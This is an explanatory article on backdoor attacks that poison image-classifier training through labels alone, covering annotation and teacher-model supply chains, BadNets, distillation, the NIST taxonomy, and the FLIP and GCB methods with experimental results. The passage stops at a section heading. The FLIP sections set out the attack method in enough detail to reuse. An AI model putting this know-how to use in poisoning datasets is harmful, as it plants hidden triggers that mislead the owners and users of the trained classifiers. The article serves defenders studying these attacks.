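# Training image classifiers on trusted images with untrusted labels or teacher models

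## Who supplies the images, the labels and the teacher model

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as truck, deer or stop sign. Developers train it by supervised learning, which means they collect images, give each one a label (the answer the program should give), and adjust the program's weights (its internal numbers) until its answers match the labels. The images and labels form the training set, and they often come from different sources. A team can download the images and inspect every one itself, then buy the labels from an annotation company, generate them with software, or copy them from a teacher, a model that someone else has already trained.

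Security researchers worry about this split because of backdoors. A classifier with a backdoor works normally on ordinary pictures but gives an answer of an attacker's choosing whenever a picture contains a trigger, such as a sticker or a faint pattern. For years the standard way to plant a backdoor was to alter some of the training images. In more recent experiments, researchers have planted backdoors through the labels alone. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes two ordinary ways for labels to come from outside the owner's control: crowd workers annotate the images, or a shared teacher model produces the labels.

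### One training set, from search query to training run

ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to train and compare classifiers. It is a good example because both its builders and its critics have described how it was made. The version used for its yearly competition has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images.

ImageNet's builders took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered the names into several image search engines. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the builders expanded the queries (adding "whippet dog" to "whippet", for example) and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A picture returned for "whippet" could enter the dataset only under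 that label, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) puts the search engines' accuracy at only about 10%.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, had to clear out the rest. Each worker got the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, with instructions to pick every picture that contained the object, even if the scene was cluttered. The workers weren't told what the other classes were, and Tsipras and colleagues argue that this made them bad at catching errors. Someone who doesn't know that the list has 24 breeds of terrier will readily accept a picture of the wrong breed, leaving the search engine's mistake in the dataset.

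Several workers voted on each picture. For every class, the builders first showed a sample to at least ten people and used the answers to decide how much agreement the remaining pictures would need, since people agree on "cat" much faster than on "Burmese cat". An independent group then checked 80 classes and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. When Tsipras and colleagues later asked new annotators about 10,000 validation images, more than a fifth contained objects from several classes, and for nearly a third of those, most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label. The two findings are compatible because a label can correctly name an object in the picture that most people wouldn't choose as the main one. For example, "spiked helmet" is a correct label for a photograph of a soldier wearing one, even if most people would say the photograph shows a uniform.

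This yes-or-no format limits what an attacker can do. A worker can accept a wrong image or reject a correct one, but cannot relabel a truck as a deer. A truck is labeled "deer" only if it was already among the deer candidates and enough workers accepted it. A dishonest party has much more control over the labels when annotators choose the class themselves, or when one contractor returns a finished label file.

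Quality control mostly catches careless workers. For the scene dataset in *Places* (2016), workers saw a definition with true and false examples, and the builders mixed in control images whose answers they knew. They kept a worker's batch of 750 pictures only if the worker got at least 90% of the controls right. A worker who deliberately mislabeled 3% of the pictures would score about 97% on the controls, and the builders would keep the batch.

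Other teams use a trained model instead of crowd workers to label the images, so whoever controls the model controls every label. Teams usually then store the labels in a separate file or folder structure from the image data until a training program reads them.

The table lists who could change a label at each stage and what a check of the images would find. In this check, the team looks for damaged files, duplicates and added patterns, and compares each stored image with the original.

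| Stage | Who could change a label | What the image check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Whoever writes the search queries or runs the search engine | Damaged or doctored pictures, but not a sound picture under the wrong class |
| Labelling instructions | The author of the definitions and example pictures | Nothing |
| Annotation | A worker, a group of workers in collusion, or their employer | Nothing |
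| Merging of votes | Whoever sets the threshold or runs the merging script | At most, that some pictures have gone missing |
| Automatic labelling | The owner of the labelling model, or anyone who has tampered with it | Nothing |
| Storage | Anyone with write access to the label file | Nothing: the image files still match their originals |
| Training | The employee or contractor who runs the training code | Nothing: the change can happen in memory |

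Catching wrong labels requires a different check, in which somebody has to compare each of the 1.2 million pictures with its label.

### Labels, triggers and how to score an attack

A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives probabilities that add up to one across all the classes, such as 0.90 truck, 0.08 car and 0.02 deer. Annotators normally supply hard labels, and teacher models can supply soft ones.

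An attacker who wants the classifier to read trucks as deer has truck as the source class (the true class of the images) and deer as the target class (the answer the attacker wants). Write f for the trained classifier and g(x) for image x with the trigger added. Two numbers then describe the attack:

clean accuracy = (test images with f(x) = true class) ÷ (all test images)

attack success rate = (source-class test images with f(g(x)) = target class) ÷ (all source-class test images)

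Papers abbreviate accuracy on clean test images as CTA or CA, and the attack's success rate on images with the trigger as PTA or ASR. A successful attack keeps both high. Clean accuracy has to stay high because a visible drop would make the owner suspicious.

The second number, attack success, does not start from zero, because even a classifier with no backdoor confuses similar classes. Dey and Islam trained on entirely correct labels and measured this baseline at 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. Definitions of attack success also vary. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole test set instead of the source class. Taken literally, this definition counts images that already belong to the target class, so with ten equally common classes, even a perfect classifier with no backdoor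 would score 10%.

### Three ways to poison a training set

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted the original backdoors, starting with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. They did this for all 90 pairings of true digit and wrong label. The error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies. On digits with the bright pixel, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.9% of the time.

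Gu and colleagues then backdoored three traffic-sign detectors, using a yellow square, an image of a bomb or an image of a flower as the trigger, each roughly the size of a Post-it note. All three detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Testing on held-out clean pictures cannot expose the backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger.

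In this attack scenario, the customer outsources the training or downloads a finished model, and so never sees the doctored pictures. A team that trains its own model is better placed to detect the attack, because it can look through the training set and find, for example, a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labeled "speed limit".

Attackers responded with clean-label attacks, in which they alter some images, usually too faintly for a person to see, and leave the correct labels in place. An inspector who compares the images with their labels then finds no mismatch. *Checkerboard* (2026) shows that such an attack can now work with very few altered images. Poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, gave attack success of up to 95.72% with a perturbation limit of 10/255.

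A label-only backdoor, also commonly called a "clean-image backdoor", changes training labels but leaves the training images untouched. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) gives a formal definition. Given training images X and their labels Y, the attacker picks some images from outside the target class, changes their labels to the target class, and hands over X with the altered labels Y′. "Clean" describes only the training images. When the attacker later wants the wrong answer, the picture given to the finished classifier must still contain the trigger.

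The names "clean-label" and "clean-image" are easy to confuse, but the attacks need different defences. Inspecting pixels may reveal a clean-label attack, but it can't reveal a clean-image attack because only the labels have been changed.

If an attacker or a tired annotator labels enough trucks as deer, the classifier will call ordinary trucks deer, with no trigger needed. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) notes that wrong labels alone can easily cause such errors, and nobody disputes this. Widespread mislabelling noticeably lowers accuracy on ordinary test images, though changing a few labels to affect particular images may not. The disputed question was whether wrong labels could teach a classifier to respond to a trigger that appeared in none of the training images.

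### What a teacher model passes on

In knowledge distillation, a small student model trains to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed the method under that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to get the quality of a big, slow model, or of many models averaged together, from a model that needs little enough computation to serve large numbers of users. According to *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025), people usually download the teacher from a public repository such as Hugging Face.

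The teacher's value lies in its soft labels. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and a setting T called the temperature, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is normally 1, and a higher T flattens the distribution. Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a truck are 4 for truck, 2 for car and 0 for deer. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature 4. The hard label would be only "truck". The soft label also indicates that this truck looks more like a car than like a deer, and the higher temperature makes the smaller probabilities large enough for the student to learn this.

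The student minimises a loss with two parts. In the standard form that Wang and Zhao set out, it is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(true label, student at temperature 1) + α × T² × KL(teacher at temperature T ‖ student at temperature T)

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the teacher's softened output and q is the student's. It is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher's output counts relative to the true label.

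The factor T² keeps the gradient from shrinking as the temperature T rises. Hinton and colleagues show that at high temperatures the gradient for each student logit zᵢ, which determines how much training changes that logit, is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ) ÷ (N × T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Training therefore moves each student logit towards the teacher's, but without the factor T² the gradient would weaken with the square of the temperature.

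If two of the teacher's numbers are swapped, so that its logits for the truck are 4, 0 and 2, its top answer is still "truck", with the same probability as before. A reviewer who reads only the top answers would see no difference between the two teachers. But at temperature 4 the soft label becomes 0.51 for truck, 0.19 for car and 0.31 for deer. A student whose own logits are still 4, 2 and 0 has a cross-entropy of about 0.14 on the true label with either teacher. Under the first teacher the KL term is zero. Under the second, T² times KL is about 0.97, and training will push the student towards the deer.

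Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from a student's training set and trained it on the teacher's soft labels for the other digits. After they corrected the student's bias for class 3, which was far too low, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. The teacher was not malicious, but the experiment shows that a student can learn about something that appears in none of its images if the teacher's labels contain the information.

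### Why clean images seemed to be enough

The later experiments test the belief that a model trained on clean images has no backdoor. Jha and colleagues report this as the accepted view, and devised to challenge it an attack called FLIP, which changes only the labels.

BadNets stamped a trigger on images, and most of its successors altered images too, which helped convince people that attacks required altered images. The belief is also intuitive because a network learns to link a pattern to a class by seeing them together, and with no pattern in the images there seems to be nothing to link. Jha and colleagues knew of only two earlier exceptions. One used a particular combination of objects as the trigger in tasks where a picture has several labels at once, and it was much weaker on single-label tasks. The other let the attacker design the trigger freely.

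The other reason came from defence research, which had started using distillation on clean images to remove backdoors. In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) used a backdoored model as the teacher and distilled it with clean, unlabelled images. They reasoned that clean images do not activate the backdoor, so the student learns only the normal behaviour. In their tests, the student performed like a model that had never had a backdoor. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean, labelled data, then uses that copy as a teacher to remove the backdoor from the original.

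Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) report some of the most persuasive results in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. They copied the suspicious model, replaced some of the copy's weights with random ones (more in the deeper layers than in the shallow ones), and trained the copy to match the original's outputs on clean pictures. For a BadNets-style backdoor, attack success fell from 99.93% to 3.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.76% to 92.15%. For a clean-label attack, attack success fell from 99.55% to 1.81%. Their loss has no true-label term (α is 1 in the formula above), so the suspect model is the only source of labels.

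The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes distillation as "knowledge filtering" that passes on only what the clean task needs. It also questions methods that fine-tune the teacher first, because it is unclear what distillation achieves if the fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor.

These defences worked on the backdoors their designers tried. However, they assume that if a picture contains no trigger, the teacher's answer on it carries nothing harmful. That holds only if the attacker has not altered the teacher's answers on clean pictures. Attackers have no reason to alter those answers for an ordinary backdoor, but they have a strong reason if they expect the teacher to be distilled.

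Backdoors sometimes spread from teacher to student even before anyone attacked that step on purpose. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) tested ten backdoors. Ordinary distillation on 10,000 clean images from the original task transferred none of them to the student. Three methods that train the student on substitute images instead of the original data each transferred between three and eight, with attack success above 90%. Backdoors also transferred through unrelated images that contained no trigger, and the paper concludes that transfer requires the poisoned teacher's supervision but not a trigger in the data.

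A student model distilled from a clean teacher can still acquire a backdoor if the images have been altered. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) demonstrates this with altered images that a clean teacher already assigns to the target class, contrary to the belief that a clean teacher makes distillation safe. Checking only the teacher or only the images is therefore not enough.

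### Where the official taxonomy puts control over labels

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), a widely used reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on attacks against machine learning, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and can do. One of its six attacker capabilities, "label limit", describes a restriction on clean-label attackers, who, unlike regular poisoning attackers, do not control the labels of their poisoned samples.

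NIST discusses label flipping, in which an attacker supplies wrong labels, under two kinds of poisoning. It lists label flipping as a simple strategy for availability poisoning, which is meant to ruin the whole model, but says it may need a large percentage of poisoned samples. It also calls label flipping effective for targeted poisoning, which is meant to affect a few chosen inputs, if the attacker controls the labelling.

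The taxonomy lists backdoors under a separate heading and requires them to have a pattern that the attacker adds "to both the poisoned samples and the testing samples". A label-only backdoor does not fit this definition, because its training images contain no added pattern. The general category of training data control could include it, since a changed label is arguably a modified sample, but the taxonomy has no specific class for it, two years after Jha and colleagues published a label-only backdoor. The September 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues has no class for it either. It divides attacks into dirty-label and clean-label, and in its notation both kinds apply a trigger to the training image.

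NIST does consider who supplies the labels, but in the opposite case, where the attacker supplies the data and someone else labels it. It calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat because attackers often don't control the labelling. In its malware detection example, an attacker can submit files, but antivirus software labels them. When a team buys labels or downloads a teacher model, the attacker doesn't control the images. A team that uses NIST's taxonomy as a checklist will find wrong labels listed as a threat to overall accuracy and to individual predictions, but backdoors listed only among attacks that alter images or tamper with the model or its code.

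## Changing only the labels: the FLIP experiment

Jha and colleagues named their attack FLIP, for Flipping Labels to Inject Poison. The attacker starts with a trigger, a source class and a target class, for example a faint striped pattern that should make the model classify trucks as deer. The attacker then labels the owner's clean images and has no other influence on the training.

### Why the attacker cannot simply search for the best labels

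On paper the task takes two lines. Write y for the full list of labels that the attacker returns, and θ(y) for the weights that the owner's network has after training on them. The attacker wants to

choose y to maximise: attack success of θ(y) + λ × clean accuracy of θ(y)

where θ(y) = the weights that minimise the training loss on the clean images with labels y

The number λ sets how much the attacker values going unnoticed. When λ is large, the attacker favours labels that preserve ordinary accuracy, even if the trigger works less often. Mathematicians call this a two-level problem because the owner's training is an optimisation inside the attacker's optimisation of the labels.

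CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so there are 10 to the power of 50,000 possible label lists. To score a single list, the attacker has to train a network on it from start to finish, which took about 40 minutes on average in the experiments by Jha and colleagues. If labels can take fractional values, the attacker can in principle use calculus to work out how a small change in each label would alter the final network, and then move every label in the helpful direction. This takes far too much computation, because the effect of each change has to be traced back through every one of the tens of thousands of weight updates in the training run. The attacker would also need to know the owner's images and network.

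FLIP replaces this goal with an easier one. The attacker takes a training run known to end in a backdoor and looks for labels on clean images that would move the weights the same way at each update.

### Copying a backdoored network's training

The attacker first uses the BadNets method to plant an ordinary backdoor in their own network. They add a copy of every truck image to the training set, with the trigger on it and the label "deer". Jha and colleagues call this network an expert. During training, the attacker saves the expert's weights at intervals, along with the batches of images used for the updates. The attacker uses the expert only as a record of training to imitate, and the owner never receives it.

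Next the attacker looks for soft labels. Starting from one saved set of weights, θₖ, they compute two separate updates. One uses the expert's own batch, including the trucks with the trigger, and leads to weights θₖ₊₁. The other uses the same batch with every triggered truck swapped for its clean original, and with soft labels that the attacker can adjust. It leads to weights φₖ₊₁. The loss is the squared distance between the two results, divided by the squared length of the expert's step:

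loss = ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² ÷ ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

A loss of 0 means the clean images with adjusted labels moved the weights exactly as the triggered images did. A loss of 1 means the two resulting sets of weights are as far apart as if the clean batch had not moved the weights at all. The division keeps the early updates, which are much larger, from dominating the result. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to lower the loss, then repeats the process from another saved set of weights.

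Each adjustment requires differentiating through only one update instead of a whole training run, so the attack takes little compute. Jha and colleagues estimate that a minimal version, with one expert and one set of labels, takes just under an hour on a single graphics processor.

If the loss were 0 at every update, training on the clean images would reproduce the expert exactly, including its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, so the owner's network drifts away from the expert's path. Jha and colleagues expect the drift to grow smoothly with the loss as long as training is not too chaotic. They don't prove this, so the evidence that FLIP works comes from the experiments.

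Last, the attacker rounds the soft labels to hard ones. Every image gets a score:

score = highest logit among the wrong classes − logit of the true class

Suppose the optimised label for one truck has logits of 3 for deer and 1 for truck, with everything else lower. Its score is 2. Another truck with 0 for deer and 4 for truck scores −4. The attacker picks the number of labels to flip, takes that many images from the top of the ranking, and gives each one its highest-scoring wrong class. All the other labels stay correct. More flips make the backdoor stronger and the loss of accuracy easier to notice. (An attacker who controls a teacher model can skip the rounding and hand over soft labels, a variant called softFLIP.)

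The scoring does not restrict the flips to one class. Dey and Islam counted 1,500 flips in a truck-to-deer attack, of which 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". In a dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 were on dogs and 1,499 changed the label to "cat". In the truck-to-deer attack, an inspector who checked only the trucks labelled "deer" would miss several hundred wrong labels.

### How clean images can teach a trigger

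A toy model with two numbers per image illustrates how pictures without stripes can teach a network about stripes. It is not part of the FLIP experiments.

The first number represents the ordinary content of the picture, and the second represents how much it resembles the trigger. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Two training images, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), have the same content but differ slightly in the trigger direction by chance, as any two photographs will. The trigger adds 5 to the second number, so neither image contains anything like it.

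Suppose the model learns by reducing half the squared error between its score and the label, with a step size of 1. Each image then changes the weights by

(label − score) × image

Raising an image's label by 1 therefore adds that image to the update, and lowering the label by 1 subtracts it. Raise the label of the first image and lower that of the second, and the update changes by

(1, 0.2) − (1, −0.2) = (0, 0.4)

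The ordinary content cancels out, leaving a change purely in the trigger direction.

After this one step, the label changes have moved the model's score for the clean image (1, 0.2) by only 0.08, but its score for the same image with the trigger, (1, 5.2), by 2.08, or 26 times as much. If training continues until the model fits both altered labels exactly, the weights change by (0, 5) in total. The clean image's score then moves by 1, to match its new label, and the triggered image's score moves by 26. The attack needs the images to vary naturally in the trigger direction. If both had been (1, 0), the effects of the two label changes would have cancelled completely and the attacker would have gained nothing.

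The toy model also suggests a simple attack on real networks, which is to find the trucks that look most like the trigger and label them "deer". Jha and colleagues tried this by multiplying each image by the trigger, pixel by pixel, adding up the products, and flipping the labels of the images with the highest totals. With 1,000 flips, attack success was 17.9%, compared with 16.2% for trucks picked at random and 99.4% for FLIP. With 1,500 flips, it was 32.0%, compared with 23.0% for trucks picked at random.

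Pixel similarity works in the toy model because each image enters the update directly. In a deep network, changing a label instead adds a multiple of the image's gradient, the direction in which the image pushes all the network's weights. This gradient changes throughout training as the network learns. Two trucks that look equally stripy can push the weights in quite different directions. FLIP compares gradients summed over whole batches, and can combine images that have no visible connection with the trigger.

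Two further measurements fit this explanation. Jha and colleagues tracked the direction of the updates that their optimised labels produced. At first these pointed the same way as updates from correct labels. After about 200 batches, a little less than one pass through the data, they switched abruptly to the direction of the backdoored expert's updates, and the loss fell at the same time. Jha and colleagues also tried an untrained expert with random weights. With 1,000 flips, attack success was only 12.1%, slightly below random choice, but it rose to 85.0% with an expert trained for a single pass. The useful gradients apparently exist only once a network has begun to learn. These results don't explain why one truck is a good choice and another isn't, and Jha and colleagues only suggest an intrinsic relationship between certain images and the trigger.

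### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used ResNet-32, a small image network with about half a million weights, and three triggers. The sinusoidal trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. According to Dey and Islam, it alters 951 of the 1,024 pixels by at most 6 brightness levels out of 255. The second trigger is a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels in each corner. The third and weakest changes the colour of three pixels. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with trucks as the source class and deer as the target. In the random baseline, the attacker labels randomly chosen trucks "deer" and then tests with the sinusoidal trigger.

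| Labels flipped (of 50,000) | Clean accuracy, sinusoidal | Attack success, sinusoidal | Attack success, corner patches | Attack success, three pixels | Attack success, random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 150 | 92.26% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | – |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | – |
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 16.2% |
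| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |

Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2% of them, makes the sinusoidal trigger work almost every time. With the corner patches, only 300 flips, or 0.6%, are enough to push the success rate above 95%.

The classifier mislabels most trucks as deer only when the trigger is present. With 1,000 flipped labels, clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower than with correct labels, a difference of about 170 of the 10,000 test images. Even if all 170 were trucks, the great majority of the 1,000 ordinary test trucks would be unaffected, but the classifier labels 994 of the 1,000 as deer when the trigger is added. With corner patches and 300 flips, the contrast is greater still, because clean accuracy falls by only half a point.

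However, average accuracy hides how much each class is affected. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* reports that accuracy on the source class fell by up to 13.3% while average accuracy fell only slightly. An owner who checks accuracy class by class is more likely to notice a problem with the truck class.

FLIP lowers clean accuracy about as much as random mislabelling does. Flipping 1,000 labels at random gave a clean accuracy of 90.95%, compared with 90.68% for FLIP. The loss depends largely on how many labels are wrong, but an attacker must mislabel the right images to create a backdoor.

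The random baseline eventually reaches 94.9% attack success, at 5,000 flips. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks, so by then all of them are labeled "deer". Clean accuracy drops to 82.97%, roughly what a classifier scores if it gets nearly all trucks wrong. The high attack success therefore comes from ordinary label poisoning, not from the trigger.

The attack also works with more than one source class. When Jha and colleagues tried to make the classifier label triggered pictures of any other class as deer, flipping 1,000 labels gave an attack success rate of 88.9%, and flipping 1,500 gave 95.6%. In the same setting, choosing which images to relabel by their similarity to the trigger took 20,000 flips to reach 91.1% and left the classifier with a clean accuracy of 56.53%.

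### Where FLIP is weak

FLIP fails with the three-pixel trigger. It reaches 29.9% at 1,500 flips, not far above the 23.0% of the random baseline, which ignores the trigger. Clean images apparently contain too little that the attack can use when the trigger is this small. An attacker who needs a particular tiny trigger is better off altering images.

The attack's success also depends on the type of network. With the sinusoidal trigger, attacks on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, succeeded 81.2% of the time at 1,000 flips and 82.4% at 1,500. Attacks on VGG-19, an older design with 144 million weights, succeeded 48.0% and 69.5% of the time. In both cases the expert had the same design as the victim, so a mismatch between the two can't explain the difference.

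For CIFAR-100, the experiment merged the dataset's finer classes into broad groups, and the attack aimed to make the model classify "large man-made outdoor things" as "fruit and vegetables". Against a ResNet-32, the attack success rate was 82.2% with 1,000 flipped labels and 95.2% with 1,500, while clean accuracy fell from 78.96% to 76.64%.

The attack was least successful on Tiny-ImageNet, the one of the three datasets that contains small photographs in 200 classes. It aimed to make the classifier label tarantulas as American alligators. The success rate was 56.0% with 500 flipped labels and was still only 57.0% with 1,500.

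The Tiny-ImageNet figure may not even show a backdoor. The dataset has 500 training images per class, so an attacker with 500 flips can relabel every tarantula. A classifier trained on those labels would call tarantulas alligators even without the trigger, about as often as it gets any class right, which is roughly 60% of the time on this dataset. With 200 classes, getting every tarantula wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most half a point, and the measured drop at 500 flips was about 0.4 points. Testing the classifier on tarantulas without the trigger would distinguish this from a real backdoor, which overall accuracy and attack success can't do.

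Fine-tuning is the most practically relevant case in which the attack is weak. Many teams start from a large network that someone else has trained on a big general dataset, and train only its last layer on their own labels. Jha and colleagues did this with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet, using labels that they had optimised with a ResNet-32 expert. Attack success was 31.1% at 1,000 flips and 40.2% at 1,500, with clean accuracy still above 94%. With a VGG-19 expert, attack success levelled off at about 30%. The labels can change only how the last layer combines existing features, so they can't train the network to detect a new pattern. That makes the attack much less reliable, but a classifier that misclassifies four in ten triggered trucks is still unsafe.

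### What the attacker has to know

The attacker doesn't need to know much about the owner's network. The attacker didn't know the random starting weights or the order of the training images in any of the tests. The main tests used many experts to average out differences in these, but a single expert still gave 98.0% attack success at 1,000 flips.

The attack also worked when the attacker guessed the wrong network design. With 1,500 flips, labels from a ResNet-32 expert gave 98.0% attack success on a ResNet-18, better than the 82.4% from a ResNet-18 expert. Labels from a ResNet-18 expert gave 95.2% on a ResNet-32. When the owner also used a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, labels from the ResNet-32 expert gave 99.2% on a ResNet-18 with 1,000 flips. Jha and colleagues conclude that the right flips depend mostly on the images and the trigger, and only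 weakly on the network.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* reports, by contrast, that FLIP fails when the victim's design differs from the expert's. Its tests used different networks and a harder attack, which turns every other class into the target at once instead of turning only trucks into deer. Both results can therefore be right. The safest reading is that the labels carry over between some related designs, but an attacker can't count on it.

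The attacker's access to the images matters much more. The next test gave the attacker only a random subset of CIFAR-10, while the owner trained on all of it.

| Share of the images the attacker has | Attack success, 1,000 flips | Attack success, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

With a fifth of the images, the attacker does no better than someone who relabels trucks at random, perhaps partly because a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks. With three fifths, the attack works nearly as well as it does with all the images.

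A contractor who labels the whole dataset could use FLIP because they have every image. So could anyone who can edit the finished label file and download the images. A single crowd worker sees only a few batches, so a group of workers would have to collude and cover a large part of the dataset between them. ImageNet's yes-or-no format would make this even harder, because FLIP requires particular images of trucks to be labeled as deer.

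The attacker also has to add the trigger to the images that the trained classifier receives. The sinusoidal pattern covers the whole image at very low contrast, so it suits an attacker who can submit image files. Jha and colleagues added all their triggers digitally, so their results don't show that a sticker on a real truck would work.

### The 2026 reproduction

Dey and Islam reran FLIP in 2026 to compare defences, including SPECTRE, which had stopped the attack in the original tests. They used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 and 1,500 label flips. With the sinusoidal trigger, attack success averaged 99.73% over three training runs, compared with the published 99.8%. Clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with 89.87%.

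For trucks and deer, Dey and Islam trained on the label file that the original team had released. This confirms that those labels plant a backdoor, but it doesn't test whether someone else can produce such labels. Their other three attacks do test this, because they generated the labels themselves with the FLIP pipeline. Attack success was 99.4% for cars classified as trucks, 94.4% for cats classified as dogs and 94.7% for dogs classified as cats. Ordinary confusion of dogs with cats accounts for little of that last figure. The attack clearly does not depend on one particular pair of classes, although an error in the original code could affect both sets of results, since Dey and Islam built on that code.

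Dey and Islam did not reproduce the corner-patch result. Their attack success was 32.4%, against a published 99.9%, although clean accuracy matched almost exactly at 89.94% and 89.91%. They put the trigger patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues had put it in all four so that it would survive the random cropping of images during training. The low figure comes from a single run, and Dey and Islam say that the two results are not directly comparable and draw no conclusions about defences from the comparison. Their result is weak evidence against the published one and fairly good evidence that a small change to the trigger can remove most of the attack's effect. Nobody has yet reported a rerun with all four corners, so the original team's experiments are still the only evidence for the most efficient attack in their paper, which reached 95.3% success with 300 wrong labels.

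## Triggers that already occur in clean images: the GCB experiment

In FLIP, the attacker starts with a trigger and searches for labels that will train a network to respond to it. An attacker can instead find a feature that some of the images already share and give those images the target label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen et al., 2024) gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If all of them are labeled "frog", a network can learn to associate clouds with that label, and clouds become the trigger.

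### Combinations of objects as triggers

*Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to multi-label classifiers, which list every object in a picture instead of naming one class. The attacker picks a combination of objects, such as pedestrian, car and traffic light, and finds the training images that contain all three. If the attacker deletes "traffic light" from the labels of those images, the trained model misses traffic lights in scenes with the full combination but still detects them elsewhere. The attacker can also add a label for an object that isn't there, or replace "car" with "truck".

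Short combinations work best. With a long one, many training images contain only some of the objects, and their correct labels teach the model the right answer. The attacker can't add images, so the combination also determines the number of wrong labels. Person, car and traffic light appear together in about 1.5% of the images in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

Chen and colleagues tested two model designs on MS-COCO, which missed the traffic light in 89.1% and 96.1% of the test scenes containing the combination. These figures include only scenes that a model without a backdoor got right. Mean average precision, the usual score for multi-label models, fell by at most half a point. After fine-tuning one of the models on 5,000 correctly labelled images, the attack success rate was still 65%.

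Rong and colleagues object that this is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't alter an arbitrary image to trigger it. This limit matters little for a driving system, since streets with pedestrians, cars and traffic lights are common and the model would fail there without any attacker present.

### A score for one corner of the image

For ordinary single-label classifiers, Rong and colleagues wanted a feature that occurs naturally but that an attacker can also add to any picture with a faint change. They used a score computed from the nine pixels in the bottom right corner:

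score = sum, over the nine pixels and three colour channels, of weight × brightness

The weights are random numbers. The attacker ranks the training images by score and labels the top 5% "frog". To fool the finished classifier, the attacker adds a faint copy of the weight pattern to the corner of a picture. This raises the score as much as possible for a change of that size.

With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, 89.9% of the test images that already had a high score were classified as frogs, compared with only 48.2% of the images that the attacker had to edit. With a small vision transformer, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%. Rong and colleagues expect that heavy data augmentation (random changes to the images during training) could disrupt the attack.

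Ordinary images that happen to have the feature also set off the backdoor, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay hidden. Suppose 5% of test images have the feature and nine tenths of those are not frogs. If the classifier calls 89.9% of these non-frogs frogs, the backdoor causes errors on about 4 in every 100 ordinary test images. The attacker can reduce these errors by relabelling fewer images, but the network then has fewer examples to learn from. When Rong and colleagues relabelled only 2%, most of the edited pictures failed to set off the backdoor.

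### What GCB looks for in the images

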